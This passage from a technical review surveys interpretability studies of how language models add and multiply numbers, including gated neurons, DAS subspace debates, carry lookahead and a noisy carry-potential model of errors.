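In the simplest arrangement, which the researchers call split, the gate reads one input and the up vector reads the other. In one period-5 split neuron, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up vector responds when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons were split on the hours task. The true number may be lower, because the criterion, as written, doesn't require the two vectors to favour different inputs. It requires only that each vector overlap at least 50% more with one input's subspace than with the other's.

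On plain addition, none of the 28 neurons was split; instead, both vectors responded to both addends. The researchers call this pattern mixed and connect it with DAS's failure to separate the addends on this task. A mixed neuron can still multiply, because the product of two mixed readings also contains $\cos x\cos y$. In one of the two parity neurons, however, the up vector's reading is negative on most prompts and depends only slightly on the inputs, so the neuron acts much like an ordinary one without a gate.

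The evidence for multiplication is therefore weakest on plain sums, the task for which Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the Clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* hypothesizes that gates combine the inputs, but it does not measure the products in the neurons' outputs, which Nanda and colleagues did in their small network. There is evidence against a simple lookup table, because the model has only six period-5 neurons and so cannot have a separate one for each of the 25 possible pairs of remainders modulo 5.

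### Does the model use the subspaces that DAS finds?

The 28 neurons come from a search that begins with DAS, and DAS has a known weakness. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying a subspace can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

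$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the component of its hidden values along the direction halfway between the first two units with the component from a run on 5. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one. This looks like a successful transfer of the input, although the third unit never changed.

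Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John visit a store, John hands something over, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Copying one DAS direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the entire MLP state slightly increased it. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

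Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right one, also fails the test for disconnected parts. Removing the part of its direction that is disconnected from the output leaves only 20% of its effect. They also noted that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's final choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components can share a task. Both sides accept that such effects can occur, so for Llama the question is whether the model uses the DAS subspace when nobody intervenes.

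The researchers applied DAS to Llama's residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. Everything the model computes at a position passes through that stream, so no earlier component can bypass the copied state. But DAS can still exaggerate effects there. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trained DAS with the same kind of loss as the Llama study at 18,221 places in the residual streams of six small models. At 16,489 of them, the learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying the whole state did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. None of their tasks involved arithmetic.

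Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the excess with a first-order approximation, in which the effects of copying a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole state. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, and a loss that rewards large effects favours such parts. They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which requires no training.

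The Llama researchers had made some comparisons of this kind by copying the whole last-token state from one weekday question into another. From about layer 18 on, the answer moved with the copied state. At layer 15, the copy changed only the offset, so copying from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" gave Saturday. These layer-15 copies gave the predicted day 81% of the time. The results support the claim that the answer forms at layer 18, and they don't rely on a learned subspace. They cannot confirm the subspace for the starting day, because the offset reaches the last token first and any whole-state copy includes it.

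The ablations answer the objection more directly, because zeroing a neuron removes something the model was computing without adding signal from another prompt. Zeroing the neurons that write into the DAS subspace cuts accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the rest of MLP 18 leaves it at 86%. Accuracy would have fallen much less in the first case if the subspace were dormant, so this is good evidence that the model normally uses at least part of it. It doesn't show that every direction in the subspace matters.

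Copying between tasks is more vulnerable to the objection, since it puts a state from one kind of prompt into another. But DAS training rewarded months on month questions and numbers on sums, so it never rewarded the model for answering 14 after a copy from "six months after August". The copied state must therefore have contained the sum. The model probably uses that sum, since month accuracy drops from 81% to 37% without the 28 neurons.

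### How general the calculator is

Queloz and Beckmann describe the 28 neurons as a general base-10 "calculator". They argue that such a circuit gives a reason to trust Llama on additions it was not trained on, as long as the circuit remains in use and controls the output. In questions about months, the circuit often does not control the output. In many of the wrong answers, the calculator had apparently produced the right sum, and the error came afterwards. The researchers did not study how Llama converts 14 into February, or whether it uses the same neurons for questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July".

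They also studied only one model. GPT-J has no gates, so it cannot multiply its inputs in the proposed way, and nobody has shown that models from other developers work out months by first computing a decimal sum. The mechanism depends on Llama having a single token for 14, which Gemma and Qwen 2.5 lack.

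## 2025–2026: adding numbers longer than one token

The helix studies cover only sums that fit in one token. A model writes a longer answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so the model has to compute whether the later digits will produce a carry before it writes the first token.

### Two sums that need a carry

With three-digit tokens, 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016 looks like this:

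| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | 111 | 382 |
| Second addend | 111 | 634 |
| Answer | 223 | 016 |

The second tokens add up to 1,016, so the model should write 016 and carry 1. But it writes the first token before the second, so unless it accounts for the carry in advance, it will add 111 + 111 and write 222 instead of 223.

With single-digit tokens, the problem can arise at every digit. In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. The answer begins with 4 only because the units add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the tens column and brings it to 10.

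Circular codes like those Fu and colleagues found in models trained on such sums can help with the second token, but they cannot determine the carry, because 1,016 and 16 have the same angles on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The carry depends on whether 382 + 634 reaches 1,000, so the model must also estimate the size of this sum. An estimate that is too low by 17 would miss the carry and make the first token 222 instead of 223.

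### How far ahead models look

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one digit ahead. They trained probes on the state from which a model writes the first digit of a three-digit sum. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which give each digit its own token, the probes identified the first digit accurately, the second less accurately, and the third less than 24% of the time.

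With two addends, the digits one column to the right determine the carry unless they add up to 9. Mistral and Gemma often got the first digit wrong when they did. Llama-3-8B had the same weakness when carrying between tokens. It did well on sums like 111,721 + 111,435, where 7 + 4 guarantees a carry, but its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where 3 + 6 is 9.

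The researchers calculate that a model guessing in the unclear cases would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to what they measured. But their calculation treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely. Since 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, guessing would give about 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The models probably also have some information about the next column.

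### Reading pieces and carries inside the model

To add long numbers, a model has to combine information from their tokens. Štefánik and colleagues applied their sinusoidal probes to the last token of long numbers in news articles. In Llama 3 1B, they recovered the immediately preceding token with 99% accuracy, so the vector at 456 in 123,456 also contains 123, which the researchers call superposition. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth preceding token. A later position could therefore get both tokens of a six-digit number from one vector, but the experiment did not test addition.

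*Addition in Four Movements* describes the order in which information about a sum becomes readable in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Linear probes at the last prompt token gave this sequence:

| Information | Layers |
|---|---|
| Form of the question ($a+b$, $b+a$ or $a+a$) | Readable by about layer 14, even for longer numbers than in training |
| Carries from the units, tens and hundreds | Improves from layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
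| The sum | Rises sharply around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
| Separate digits of the sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
| Correct token ranked first by the logit lens | First occurs in layers 23 to 31, most often 30 |

The paper infers that the model computes sums in stages instead of recalling them. But the carries and the sum become readable at about the same depth, so the probes don't show that the model uses carries to get the sum. The carry experiment also did not test carrying between tokens, because each addend was a three-digit number encoded as a single token.

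Researchers have had trouble using interventions to find a carry that the model relies on. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of Llama 3 8B's units-digit neurons from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, so that the units would add up to 12 instead of 8. If those neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. The copy mainly raised the probability of 572, so the carry must come at least partly from elsewhere.

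In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change carries directly in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct while the model wrote out its working. Probes could decode the carries, but steering along the probes' directions did not control them. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and activation patching produced it in none. The model may spread the carry over many places, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

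### The carry potential

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They studied Qwen3-4B, which has one token per digit, on sums of three 10-digit numbers. For the column at position $p$, they define the carry potential as

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, without carries. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is

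$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51.$$

A column's carry potential is the total of everything to its right, divided by the column's place value. For the hundreds column, that is (23 + 92 + 36) / 100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry, the answer (651) begins with 6.

In what Wen and colleagues call the noisy quantization model, the network's estimate is $\hat\Phi = \Phi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a bell-curve distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$. An error occurs when the noise moves the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of this is approximately

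$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers carries that are too small by 1, and the second covers carries that are too large by 1.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.05. A potential of 1.51 is almost ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so the carry is practically always right. In 166 + 166 + 166 = 498, the hundreds column has a potential of 1.98, only 0.4 standard deviations below 2. The estimate reaches 2 about 34% of the time, and the answer then begins with 5 instead of 4.

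### Testing the noise model

As predicted, Qwen3-4B often made off-by-one errors when the potential was near a whole number and rarely made them when it was about halfway between two. The formula fitted the error rates with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and a noise level $\sigma$ of about 0.05. The noise grew to 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five. Wen and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but the first and last digits of the answer behaved differently from the rest.

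A one-digit lookahead also predicts errors near whole numbers, where distant digits matter, but the two accounts differ in how near the errors should be. With three addends, a one-digit lookahead cannot determine the carry whenever the next column adds up to 8, even if the potential is only 0.82. Noise of 0.05 would rarely cause an error at that potential. The small fitted value of $\sigma$ therefore suggests that Qwen3-4B uses more than one digit of lookahead.

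Wen and colleagues also pushed final-layer states along the direction from an average state for the digit 4 with a carry of 1 to an average state for the digit 5 with a carry of 2. The answer changed after a smaller push for states near a threshold than for states far from it. This is weak evidence for a carry variable, because pushing from states that produce 4 towards states that produce 5 would favour 5 with or without such a variable, and a less certain answer should be easier to change whatever the source of the uncertainty.

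### Correcting the digits

To correct errors, Wen and colleagues trained two small networks on Qwen3-4B's final-layer state. One predicts the last digit of the column's sum without the carry, and the other predicts the carry potential. If no plausible carry can explain the digit the model is about to write, the method replaces it with the digit that the two predictions imply. A tolerance of 0.1 means that a predicted potential of 1.95 allows a carry of either 1 or 2. The table also includes a simpler method, in which a probe predicts the correct digit directly:

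| Method | Digits right | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% | – | – | 28.1% |
| Direct replacement | 89.1% | 31.7% | 97.7% | 30.0% |
| Carry check, no tolerance | 87.3% | 44.4% | 94.1% | 23.2% |
| Carry check, tolerance 0.1 | 89.6% | 30.5% | 98.1% | 32.4% |

Without tolerance, the method corrects more errors but also makes so many correct digits wrong that fewer whole answers are correct. This would be expected if estimates near a threshold are unreliable.

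Replacing the predicted carry with the true one raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the predicted column sum with the true one raised it to only 90.5%, so the probes recover the carry less reliably than the column sum. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often has the right information internally even when it writes the wrong digit. The results support this for some errors, but the method leaves more than two thirds of errors uncorrected. The probes also have two hidden layers, so they may do some of the calculation themselves.

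### Multiplication errors

Long multiplication also ends with adding columns, so the same noise might explain its errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this in *Close enough?* (October 2026) on 16,991 products and five small models. For two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best fit of the noise model had an $R^2$ of −1.74, which is worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. One reason may be that the potentials are much larger. The carry in a sum of three numbers is at most 2, but in 99 × 99 the potential reaches 17.

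When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, however, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, as expected from carry noise, though only the longest products have digits there. The parity effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which each got less than 30% of the products right.

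Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B represents parity more reliably than the exact digit. They did not examine the model's internals, but a known way of representing digits would have this effect. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a small multiplication network placed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Confusing a digit with its neighbor on the same pentagon would preserve parity. The digits are ordered around each pentagon by their remainder modulo 5, so 2 would be mistaken for 6 or 8. If Qwen3.5-2B used this representation, its wrong tens digits should mostly differ from the correct ones by 4 or 6, rather than 2.

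Another small network gives better causal evidence about carries. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. With a space between digits, the best one got 89% of products right, versus 1% without spaces. At the space before an answer digit, the carry into that column appeared as an angle on a ring. The researchers replaced the vector at the space before the thousands digit with one from another product, which had a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. Making this swap after the fifth of six layers changed the digit as predicted in 84% of cases in one test and at least 95% in another. The vector might contain the column's total, including the carry, rather than the carry alone, since the two change together in these pairs. Most of the remaining errors were off by one.

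### Off by ten and off by one

When each number is one token, as for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B in the studies above, wrong sums are often off by a multiple of 10. In Qwen3-4B, 93% of the wrong digits at the position that Wen and colleagues examined were off by one. The two patterns are similar because a tens digit that is off by one makes the whole number wrong by 10.

The two mechanisms fail on different sums. If a model gets the last digit from short waves and the size from a separate estimate, an error of 10 requires the estimate to be off by more than 5, whatever the digits are. GPT-J's errors of 10 were not significantly linked to carrying. If a model rounds a carry potential, a tiny error in that potential is enough to make the sum wrong, but only near a threshold, so 166 + 166 + 166 is risky and 123 + 392 + 136 is not. The comparison is loose because GPT-J added two short numbers and Qwen3-4B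 added three long ones.

### Circles in models with digit tokens

Probes find period-10 circles in pretrained models with single-digit tokens, but nobody has yet shown that these models use the circles to add. In Mistral 7B, Levy and Geva's circular probes read every digit of a number correctly 92% of the time. However, they intervened only in Llama 3 8B, which does not split numbers into single digits. They moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10. On questions such as "375 + 0 =", the model then gave the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half.

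*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) found that representations of the answer's first digit are arranged in a circle in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. A circular probe predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. A probe with a separate direction for each digit did equally well, so the accuracy doesn't establish that the representation is circular. Sun and colleagues also did not test whether moving the model's internal states around the circle changed the digit it wrote.

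Qwen3-4B's final layer may not arrange digits in a circle. Wen and colleagues found them roughly in a row, with 0 and 9 far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbours. However, the final layer has to separate the ten output tokens, and earlier layers could still use circles. Rotating the period-10 circle by 36° in those layers would test this. If the model uses the circle, 4 should become 5 and 9 should become 0.
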